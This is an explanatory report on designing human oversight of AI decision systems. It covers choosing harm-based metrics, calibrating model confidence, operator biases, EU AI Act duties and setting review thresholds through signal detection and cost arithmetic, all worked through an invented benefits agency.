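# Metrics and Thresholds for Human Oversight of AI: When Operators Should Intervene, and When to Show Them the Threshold

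## Human oversight, intervention thresholds and operator bias

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system in use and to correct, reverse or stop it when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, employers and public authorities use it as a safeguard where part of a decision is automated. An organisation that sets it up has to choose what to measure, what value of each measure should prompt a person to intervene, and whether that person sees this threshold before judging the case.

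A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a week. The system gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a week. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. Because the agency doesn't know in advance which decisions are wrong, it gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. A higher score marks a decision as more likely to be wrong, but the score only ranks decisions, so 62 does not mean a 62% chance of error. This score is a metric, a quantity that an organisation measures, on one output or on the whole system, to judge whether something is wrong. The agency has set a threshold of 60, the value at which it wants a person to look. A decision that scores 60 or more is flagged and sent to an operator, who watches the system and can correct, reverse or stop it.

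One operator is reviewing a flagged claim from a part-time cleaner. The system refused the claim because his employer's wage records show more income than he declared, and the refusal scored 62. She can let the refusal stand or override it, which means reversing or disregarding the system's decision.

Without a threshold, she would not know when to act. Reading all 10,000 claims at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a week, the working time of about 42 people. Even for a single claim, she would have no agreed standard for how much doubt calls for a closer look. Seeing the threshold gives her that standard, but she also knows the refusal is suspect before she reads the claim, so she may judge the score instead of the claim itself.

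Authority to intervene is of little use to operators who cannot tell when to use it, as a case from Poland shows. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisors had formal authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override the algorithm. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides altogether. Because these problems occurred together, the case cannot show how much the missing guidelines mattered by themselves.

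### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Intervening means acting on what monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the system. Oversight succeeds if harms become less likely and less severe, so having a person in the loop is not enough.

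Under this definition, people should intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. The agency's threshold of 60 is an established criterion, but an operator who notices something wrong with a decision that scored 40 also has good reason to act on her own judgement. The definition does not rank the triggers, so it does not settle what she should do when the score and her reading of the file disagree. The framework does not supply any values either. The organisation has to fill in the decision thresholds and decision rules in the framework's template for documenting an oversight arrangement.

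Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight, which in the invented agency would involve different people:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The operator with the cleaner's claim works here.
- Systemic oversight looks at aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and leads to recalibration, redesign or retraining. An analyst who tracks the weekly error rate works here.
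- Compliance oversight enforces regulatory and contractual obligations. An officer who reads claimants' complaints and can order the system's retraining works here.

A threshold that works for one layer can be useless in another. If the error rate doubled, the agency would make 400 wrong decisions a week instead of 200, yet each might look ordinary to the operator who opened it. Conversely, a stable error rate of 2% doesn't help the cleaner if his refusal is one of the errors. The layers need to share information, and responsibilities need to be clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

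How much the agency should expect of its operator depends on what it wants from oversight. The least demanding version in the framework is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person must recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding version, synergy, requires her to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. An operator who reverses every flagged refusal would catch some errors but fall short of synergy, because she would also reverse correct refusals.

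*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that an operator must meet for oversight to be effective, and treats them as jointly sufficient. The operator needs causal power (a real ability to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it), self-control (the ability to decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risks the role exists to reduce).

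Oversight can fail even when a human remains formally in charge. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the external advisory group that Ofqual had set up had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An operator whose stop button does nothing also lacks the power to intervene. Operators need self-control too, which depends partly on how their job is designed. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Oversight then fails even though the person has the controls and the information.

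The case nearest to the invented agency is Robodebt, the automated debt recovery system that Australia ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, since the staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. No threshold would have fixed this, because operators who are judged on how many cases they close will keep closing them whatever number they are shown.

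A threshold does affect epistemic access, and it can both improve and undermine it. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting outputs for review among the things that improve access, because a person can examine a subset properly when she could not do so for everything. Among the things that undermine access, they list seeing a system's output before judging the case. A visible risk score has both effects. Their account is conceptual, and they acknowledge that linking particular features to particular conditions will sometimes need considerable empirical work. It explains why the dilemma arises but does not measure its size.

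### Three biases and one claim

Psychologists have separate names for the ways the score of 62 could mislead the operator. Suppose the refusal is correct because the cleaner earned more than he declared in each of the past six months. The file contains the wage records, his bank statements and a letter in which the employer admits to a payroll mistake in March.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. An operator with this bias takes the flag as proof of an error and reverses the refusal without opening the documents. Because the two automated outputs disagree, she could also make the opposite mistake, deferring to the refusal because the system made it and dismissing the flag. In both cases she relies on an automated output instead of her own search. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that psychologists understand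 this bias primarily in terms of how people direct their attention. It need not come from laziness. Someone who accepted every decision of the invented system unread would be right 98 times out of 100, and Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is that reliable. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness.

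Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence so that it supports a conclusion already in mind. Here the operator does open the file. But she has seen the refusal flagged as probably wrong, so she looks for the reason, finds the employer's letter about March and stops without reading the other five months of wage records in the same folder. Because she can cite a document for her decision, the mistake is harder to spot afterwards than if she had never opened the file.

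Anchoring is the tendency of a number or answer seen first to pull a later estimate toward it. Suppose the operator reads everything with equal care, and the agency asks her to rate how doubtful the refusal is on the same scale from 0 to 100. She would have written 20 without seeing the score, but after seeing a score of 62 she writes 45. (These figures are also invented.) The score can shift her estimate even if she doesn't believe it is right or know that the threshold is 60.

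The differences matter because a remedy for one bias may not affect another. If the agency made its operators open every document before deciding, it would prevent the reversal made without reading them. The rule would do less to correct a slanted reading, since operators can open a document without weighing it, and there is no obvious reason why it should remove the influence of the first number. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they add up to enough evidence to intervene. In those terms, automation bias ends the gathering too early, confirmation bias skews which cues count, and anchoring shifts the operator's starting point.

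Anchoring and confirmation bias will overlap in a real review. Sterz and colleagues describe a judge who sees a high risk score for reoffending and becomes more likely to conclude that the defendant is high-risk. They explain that the anchor makes people selectively aware of information consistent with it, so a number can lead to the same one-sided reading of the evidence as a conclusion the reviewer already holds.

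This also applies to decisions that the system does not flag. Suppose the operator opens a second refusal, with a score of 58, during a routine check. Its score is only four points from the cleaner's, and the evidence in the two files may be equally thin. But because only the cleaner's score crossed the threshold, the operator is inclined to look for errors in that refusal and to confirm the second. The likely mistakes are therefore overturning the cleaner's refusal when it is correct and approving the second when it is wrong. A further check of the second claim is unlikely, since the agency has already treated it as safe. An obvious response is to have the operator record a judgement before she sees the score, which both Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS discuss.

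### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop and supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

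Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain the choice, which they consider a poor one. The Act doesn't mention confirmation bias, which can also lead overseers into error, or algorithm aversion, people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than another person even when the algorithm is more accurate. They also see a risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have told operators that the bias exists. Such a warning would do little for an operator who has already read the file diligently, looking for faults.

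The Act also divides duties awkwardly. It places the duty of awareness on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where workload and working conditions also contribute to it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. For example, a provider may build the screen that shows a risk score of 62 in red, but the agency using it decides how many claims an operator must clear in an hour.

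Article 14 contains no numerical thresholds, such as how likely an error must be before a person reviews a decision or how many errors should halt a system. A provider may adopt its own figure, but Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show that this does not decide whether a selection is fair. The provider in their example sets a benchmark that the selection rate for a minority group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The ratio of the two rates is 75%, which misses the benchmark, though inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The deployer may still judge the selection fair. Missing the benchmark gives its overseers a reason to examine the selection, but they are not bound by the provider's ratio and must make their own judgement by considering EU non-discrimination law.

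It would be difficult to prove afterwards that bias distorted the oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision will rarely be enough, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points, and for many decisions the unbiased answer is uncertain. They expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. An agency that wants to defend its arrangement therefore needs records of what its operators saw and when they decided.

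None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under sectoral legislation, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The earlier date is relevant to a benefits agency because it covers access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment kept the duty for deployers to put competent people in charge of oversight (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

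Technical standards should eventually turn Article 14 into something an engineer can follow. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for prEN 18229-3, which provides terminology, requirements and guidance on human oversight for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists it as a draft, indicated by the prefix "pr". Laux and Ruschemeier would like such standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that they cover every relevant bias and not just the one in the Act. Legislators postponed the duties partly to give companies access to the standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. But they set fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are published, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital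 Omnibus* (2026) stresses, so the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the oversight standard is ready.

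## Choosing what to measure

Article 14 doesn't list any metrics, so the benefits agency has to choose its own. It will do better to base them on the harm it wants to prevent than to display whatever numbers the system already produces and hope that operators find them useful.

### From harm to metric

The agency first names a harm, then identifies the failure that would cause it. Next, it looks for a sign of that failure that appears before anyone suffers, and decides what the operator should do when she sees it. The template from Gaube and colleagues follows much the same order, from the risks of the task and the system's known failure modes to the signals, the decision and the intervention.

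The system might refuse benefit to a claimant who is entitled to it, leaving him unable to pay his rent. One possible cause is a payroll mistake that the system treats as real income. In that case, the wages the employer reported for a month would be higher than the amount that reached the claimant's bank account. The agency can compare the two figures before it sends the refusal, and the operator can hold the letter while she asks the employer for a corrected record. In the cleaner's file, this metric would flag March and none of the other five months. That helps the operator more than a score of 62, because she knows which document to check and what evidence would resolve the case.

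Other harms lead to other metrics. These examples are also invented:

| Harm | Failure behind it | Sign before the harm | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-employed claimant goes without income | The system learned mostly from employees' claims | The claim is unlike those the system learned from | A specialist decides the claim by hand |
| A claimant loses benefit under a rule that no longer applies | The system uses last year's income limit | The refusal fails a check against the current limit | The operator reverses the refusal and reports the fault |
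| A tenant loses her home after the agency stops her housing payment | Any error in the decision to stop it | The decision would end a housing payment | The operator approves or rejects it before it takes effect |

Organisations are most likely to leave the last column blank, which leaves the operator without the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require. Suppose the operator's screen shows that the system's accuracy fell to 97.6% this month. She can't retrain the system, and the figure doesn't single out any of the files in front of her, so she can only become a little more doubtful about each of them. The same number is useful to the analyst, who tracks error rates over time and can ask for a correction.

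A sign can also come too late to prevent harm. Successful appeals are good evidence that a refusal was wrong, but they arrive weeks after the claimant has missed the rent. A sign that exists only in a system log doesn't prevent harm either. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the information has to reach the overseers, they have to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly.

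### Metrics for a single output

Most metrics for a single output estimate whether that output is wrong. The most common is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. Suppose the agency's system uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read claim files. The agency could compute confidence from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next piece of text. As *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains, this requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers often withhold. The agency could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model but depends on how well the model can assess itself.

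The agency can also use disagreement as a signal. It can have two models decide the same claim, or have one model decide it several times, and flag the claim if the answers differ. Repetition takes much more computation, since five runs of each claim would mean 50,000 runs a week. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a decision is correct when the two models learned from the same past decisions, because both may have picked up the same mistake.

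A third metric is distance from familiar inputs, or how far a claim differs from those the system learned from. Gaube and colleagues include signs of this difference among the cues that overseers need. However, the metric can flag an unusual claim that is easy to decide and miss an ordinary one that contains a payroll error.

Rule checks compare an output with a fixed standard, such as the legal income limit. They are easy to explain, and an operator who sees one fail knows what has gone wrong. But they catch only the faults someone wrote a rule for. Checking an output against the income limit, for example, will not reveal that an employer's wage record is wrong.

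### Why consequence needs its own trigger

The size and reversibility of a decision's effects are a different kind of metric because they don't indicate whether the decision is correct. Suppose 300 of the week's decisions would each stop a housing payment. The system is 99% confident in each decision, and 99% of them are correct, so three tenants will lose payments they are entitled to. If the agency reviews only decisions with confidence below 95%, it will miss all three errors. It can repay the money later, but a tenant who has been evicted won't get her flat back as a result.

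A consequence trigger sends all 300 decisions to an operator, regardless of confidence. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours a week, a little more than one person's working time. The agency could not review all 10,000 claims this way, so it has to decide which consequences are serious enough to require review.

Recent guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, follows the same reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes and recommends defined intervention points based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer as a person would, recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope.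 It suggests that a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is not enough by itself where irreversible effects would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Singapore document also allows organisations to relax approval requirements once an agent has shown it is reliable. This is sensible for actions that someone can undo, but harder to justify for the housing payments, because better reliability reduces the number of wrongful evictions without making any one of them less serious. The agency may do better to change the action itself. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends preferring reversible steps, such as drafts, dry runs and staged execution. If the agency gave tenants four weeks' notice before stopping a payment, it would discover many errors while it could still correct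 them, and fewer decisions would need approval in advance.

### Calibration

In the housing example, 99% confidence meant that the system was right 99% of the time. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy in this way, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies.

Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

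ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

Suppose the agency wants a person to see any decision with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, so it flags every decision with confidence below 95%. (Low confidence is a warning, unlike a low risk score.) The table splits the week's 10,000 decisions and 200 errors into easy, middling and hard claims, and shows the confidence that three systems might report. All the figures are invented.

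| Claims | Decisions | Wrong | Share correct | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 40 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Middling | 1,500 | 60 | 96% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 97% | 99% |

System A is calibrated. The threshold flags its 500 hard claims, which contain half of all the errors. System B is overconfident, and the same threshold flags nothing, so all 200 errors go through. The agency could fix this by raising the threshold, because system B still gives the hard claims the lowest confidence. If the agency checked a sample of past decisions, it would find that 20% of those made with 97% confidence were wrong, and it could set the threshold at 98%. No threshold works for system C, because one at 99% or below flags nothing and one above 99% flags all 10,000 decisions.

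ECE alone would not show this difference. It is about 0.016 for system B and 0.01 for system C, so system C's useless score looks slightly better. A system that reported 98% for every claim would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone choose which claims to review. The agency therefore also needs a measure of ranking. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Systems A and B both reach about 0.84, while system C stays at 0.5, the same as guessing.

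### How well language models judge their own answers

Recent studies of language models contain examples resembling both system B and system C. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap is an average of errors in opposite directions. In one of the tests, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years. The researchers computed the true probability from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they reported 80.5%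 against 92.0%. Their confidence varied less than the true probability, so they were overconfident in the hard cases, where an operator most needs a warning. An agency therefore can't calibrate a score on routine claims and rely on it for difficult ones.

In the same study, models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports on this test, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Overseeing a system that is wrong only 2% of the time requires fine distinctions between 95% and 100%, but such scores take almost no values in that range.

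ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, running each model three times. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where 0 is perfect. Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer at 0.105, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The authors stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those were the same two models with the same rounded score, so this comparison is thin. The five failures are better evidence that reasonable accuracy does not guarantee a usable confidence score. A quarter of the questions were also unanswerable by design, which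 is harsher than most office work.

Harder tasks produced much larger gaps between stated confidence and success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it settled nine (10.3%), although its average stated probability was 61.7%. It was better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to settle them, with an AUROC of 0.714. An 80% threshold would have selected nine conjectures, and the model settled three of those, which is far below its stated probabilities but well above its overall success rate. The ranking result is based on only nine successes, and because the model chose the conjectures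 itself, the study doesn't cover cases where its confidence is below 50%.

AI agents also tend to be overconfident on more practical work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the reviews drew on more information, but the difference was not always statistically significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Measuring uncertainty may also have made the agents slightly less successful. Across five underlying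 models, average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method of estimating uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

Small models can come close to system C. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Probabilities from inside the model separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than these stated percentages do. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers has access to those probabilities and should start with them.

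None of these studies involved benefit decisions, and their figures vary too much for the agency to use one to correct stated confidence. It has to compare stated confidence with outcomes on its own claims, separately for easy and hard ones. Until then, it can use stated confidence to decide which files to read first, but should not treat 95% confidence as a one-in-twenty chance of error.

### Proxies, averages and self-assessment

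A metric can also fail because it measures something easier to measure than the harm. Suppose the agency wants to know how many of its refusals are wrong and counts appeals, because it already has the data. A low count could mean that the refusals are sound, or that claimants did not understand the letter or had no energy left to contest it. Those claimants may be the ones a wrong refusal hurts most. Robodebt's income discrepancies were a similarly unreliable proxy for debt. To test a proxy, the agency can draw a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, have experienced staff decide them from scratch, and check how often the proxy would have identified the errors they find.

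Averages can hide a group that the system serves badly. If 400 of the week's claims come from self-employed people and the system gets 64 of them wrong, their error rate is 16%. The other 9,600 claims contain 136 errors, a rate of 1.4%, so the overall rate is still 2%. Overall calibration can hide the same problem. A system that reported 98% confidence for every claim would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would be right on only 84% of self-employed people's claims. The agency can find these problems only if it decides beforehand which groups matter, records who belongs to them, and calculates error rates and calibration for each group.

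Another weakness of confidence as an oversight metric is that it comes from the system the operator is supposed to check. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On a standard multiple-choice benchmark, the models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs, by an average of about 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and about 27 when they chose a label such as "high" or "very low".

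This suggests that the agency could easily improve the check by presenting the system's decision as someone else's before asking how reliable it is. Kaddour and colleagues got their best calibration with a similar technique, telling the agent to look for bugs. Neither technique makes the check independent, because a model that misread a wage record the first time may well misread it again, whoever appears to have written the answer. A comparison with the bank statements avoids this problem because the evidence comes from outside the model. The agency should have at least one metric based on outside evidence for each serious harm.

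### Setting human involvement by accuracy, precision and recall

*Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), a healthcare preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts with standard performance figures and derives the amount of human involvement from them, the reverse of the harm-to-metric procedure. Accuracy above 90% counts as low risk, 80 to 89% as medium and 75 to 80% as high, with similar bands for the other metrics. A low-risk system runs by itself, subject to audits, alerts and periodic review. People check a medium-risk system's outputs as it runs, and a qualified person makes the final decision when a system is high-risk. The scheme is attractive because an auditor can see exactly why a system received the oversight it did.

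The preprint illustrates the method with a system that screens 1,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The system refers 200 of them to a specialist, of whom 160 have disease that needs a referral, and misses another 20 who have it. Accuracy is 94%. Precision, the share of referred people who have the disease, is 80%. Recall, the share of people with the disease whom the system refers, is 89%. The example labels both precision and recall low risk, although the preprint's own bands make them medium. The system is still rated medium risk, because a different figure falls in that band and the worst result sets the overall rating. If the hospital had chosen recall as its key metric, which the preprint also permits, the wrong label would have moved the system into the class with the least human involvement.

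The larger problem is that these figures don't measure how serious an error is or whether anyone can reverse it. Accuracy counts an unnecessary referral and an overlooked disease as one error each, even though the referral only takes up an appointment and the overlooked disease may leave a patient blind. Precision and recall separate the two kinds of error, but not by their consequences. The preprint does say that organisations should combine performance with the system's inherent risk and adapt the bands to the consequences of errors. However, its worked example uses only the performance figures, and its conclusion allows either kind of risk to determine the oversight on its own.

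The invented benefits system would score 98% for accuracy, well within the low-risk band, while making 200 wrong decisions a week, some of which could stop a housing payment. The preprint also acknowledges that strong overall performance can coexist with disparities between groups, but nothing in its bands would alert anyone to the self-employed claimants.

The figures also do not show whether human involvement would help. The method assigns more human involvement to weaker systems, which assumes that people can recognise the errors and act on them. If the eye-screening system misses disease because a photograph is blurred, a doctor looking at the same photograph may miss it too. Knowing that recall is 89% would not help her find the 20 patients, but a measure of image quality could, if the clinic can call patients back for another photograph.

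## Setting the threshold for reviewing a single decision

Even with a good metric, the agency has to choose a threshold. It chose 60, but it could have chosen 55 or 65, which would have changed how many files operators read. The best threshold depends on how well the score separates wrong decisions from correct ones, how common errors are, how much a review costs and how much harm a review prevents.

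### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory is the usual tool for setting this threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In their illustration, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor can treat every reading of 30 or more as a sign of disease, but some healthy eyes will be above that cut-off and some diseased ones below it. If she lowers the cut-off, she will find more disease but also alarm more healthy people.

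A better test reduces the overlap but seldom removes it. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on algorithms that score air passengers as security threats, assumes that the scores of dangerous and harmless passengers will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Someone therefore has to decide which mistakes to accept.

Suppose the invented agency's correct decisions score 50 on average and its wrong ones 70, and that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting 50 from each score and dividing by 10 simplifies the arithmetic. Correct decisions then have a mean score of 0 and wrong ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold of 60 becomes 1.

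With a threshold of 1.0, the agency flags about 15.9% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which produces 1,555 false alarms. It also flags about 84.1% of the 200 wrong decisions, or 168, and misses the other 32. The table shows the results for other thresholds, with precision as the share of flagged decisions that are wrong.

| Threshold | In standard units | Flags | Wrong decisions flagged | Misses | Precision |
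|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.5 | 3,210 | 187 | 13 | 6% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1,723 | 168 | 32 | 10% |
| 65 | 1.5 | 793 | 138 | 62 | 17% |
| 70 | 2.0 | 323 | 100 | 100 | 31% |

Even at 70, more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that low precision is common even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. In an extreme case, the US aviation authority considered a luggage detector for plastic explosives that would have caught 95% of explosives and raised a false alarm for 5% of harmless bags. Because explosives are so rare, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for every real find, according to an estimate Swets and colleagues cite.

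Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion, which an accuracy figure combines. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which is 2 for the agency's score. The criterion is how much evidence someone needs before calling a case positive. Moving the threshold changes the criterion but not the sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI usually measure accuracy and agreement with the system, and so overlook whether the design has changed how much evidence people demand.

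People without a common criterion may apply very different ones. In a 1970s US Air Force study described by Swets and colleagues, more than 100 technicians at 17 bases used ultrasound to inspect the same 149 metal specimens for cracks. The share of uncracked specimens that a technician called cracked ranged from none to almost all. Accuracy also varied widely from base to base, so a shared threshold would have removed only part of the inconsistency.

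### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, L the loss that a correction would prevent, and C the cost of a review. The agency pays C every time an operator opens a file, and avoids L only if the decision was wrong. On average, then, a review is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose an uncorrected error costs the agency 50 times as much as a review. The agency should then review any decision with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, even if the decision is probably correct. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

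To apply the rule, the agency has to turn a score into a probability. It starts with the odds before anyone looks at the score, 200 wrong decisions to 9,800 correct ones, and multiplies them by the height of the "wrong" curve relative to the "correct" curve at that score. For these two curves, with x as the score in standard units, that gives

odds of an error = (200 / 9,800) × e^(2x − 2).

At x = 1.0 the curves are equally high, so the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 49, a probability of exactly 2%. The best threshold is therefore 60. The general formula in Swets and colleagues gives the same answer. It multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong decisions (49) by the ratio of the cost of reviewing a correct decision to the net gain from reviewing a wrong one (1/49). The result, 1, is the ratio of the curve heights at the best threshold.

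In the invented example, reading all 10,000 files would cost 10,000 units a week. Reading none would cost the same, because the agency would miss 200 errors at 50 units each. With a threshold of 60, the agency spends 1,723 units on reviews and loses about 1,590 to missed errors, for a total of roughly 3,310.

The right threshold depends on the chance of an error in the decisions closest to it. A finding that nine out of ten flags are false alarms is not by itself a reason to raise the threshold, because that figure is an average over all flagged decisions, including some that score 80 or 90. The cleaner's refusal, with a score of 62, has about a 3% chance of being wrong, which is still enough to justify ten minutes of an operator's time.

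The calculation so far assumes that operators find every error in the files they open. They will miss some, partly because gaps in attention, motivation and training can keep them from noticing the relevant cues, as Gaube and colleagues point out. If operators catch 70% of flagged errors, a review of a wrong decision prevents 35 units of loss on average, so p must exceed 1/35, or about 2.9%. The best threshold rises to about 1.18 in standard units, or just under 62. The agency then flags about 1,320 decisions, and operators correct 111 of the 159 errors among them. Weaker reviewers get fewer files because each review prevents less harm but takes just as long.

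Reviews can also introduce errors. Suppose operators find every error but also overturn 5% of the correct decisions they review, perhaps because the flag has made them suspicious, and each wrongful override also costs 50 units. Reviewing a correct decision then costs 3.5 units on average instead of 1, and the best threshold rises from 60 to about 66. An agency that ignores wrongful overrides will therefore set its threshold too low.

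The loss L can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, refusing a card payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs the bank $20 if it is legitimate. Approving the payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only when the chance is above about 23%. The consequence trigger for housing payments follows the same reasoning. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, reviewing every one is worthwhile when a wrongly stopped payment does more than 100 units of harm.

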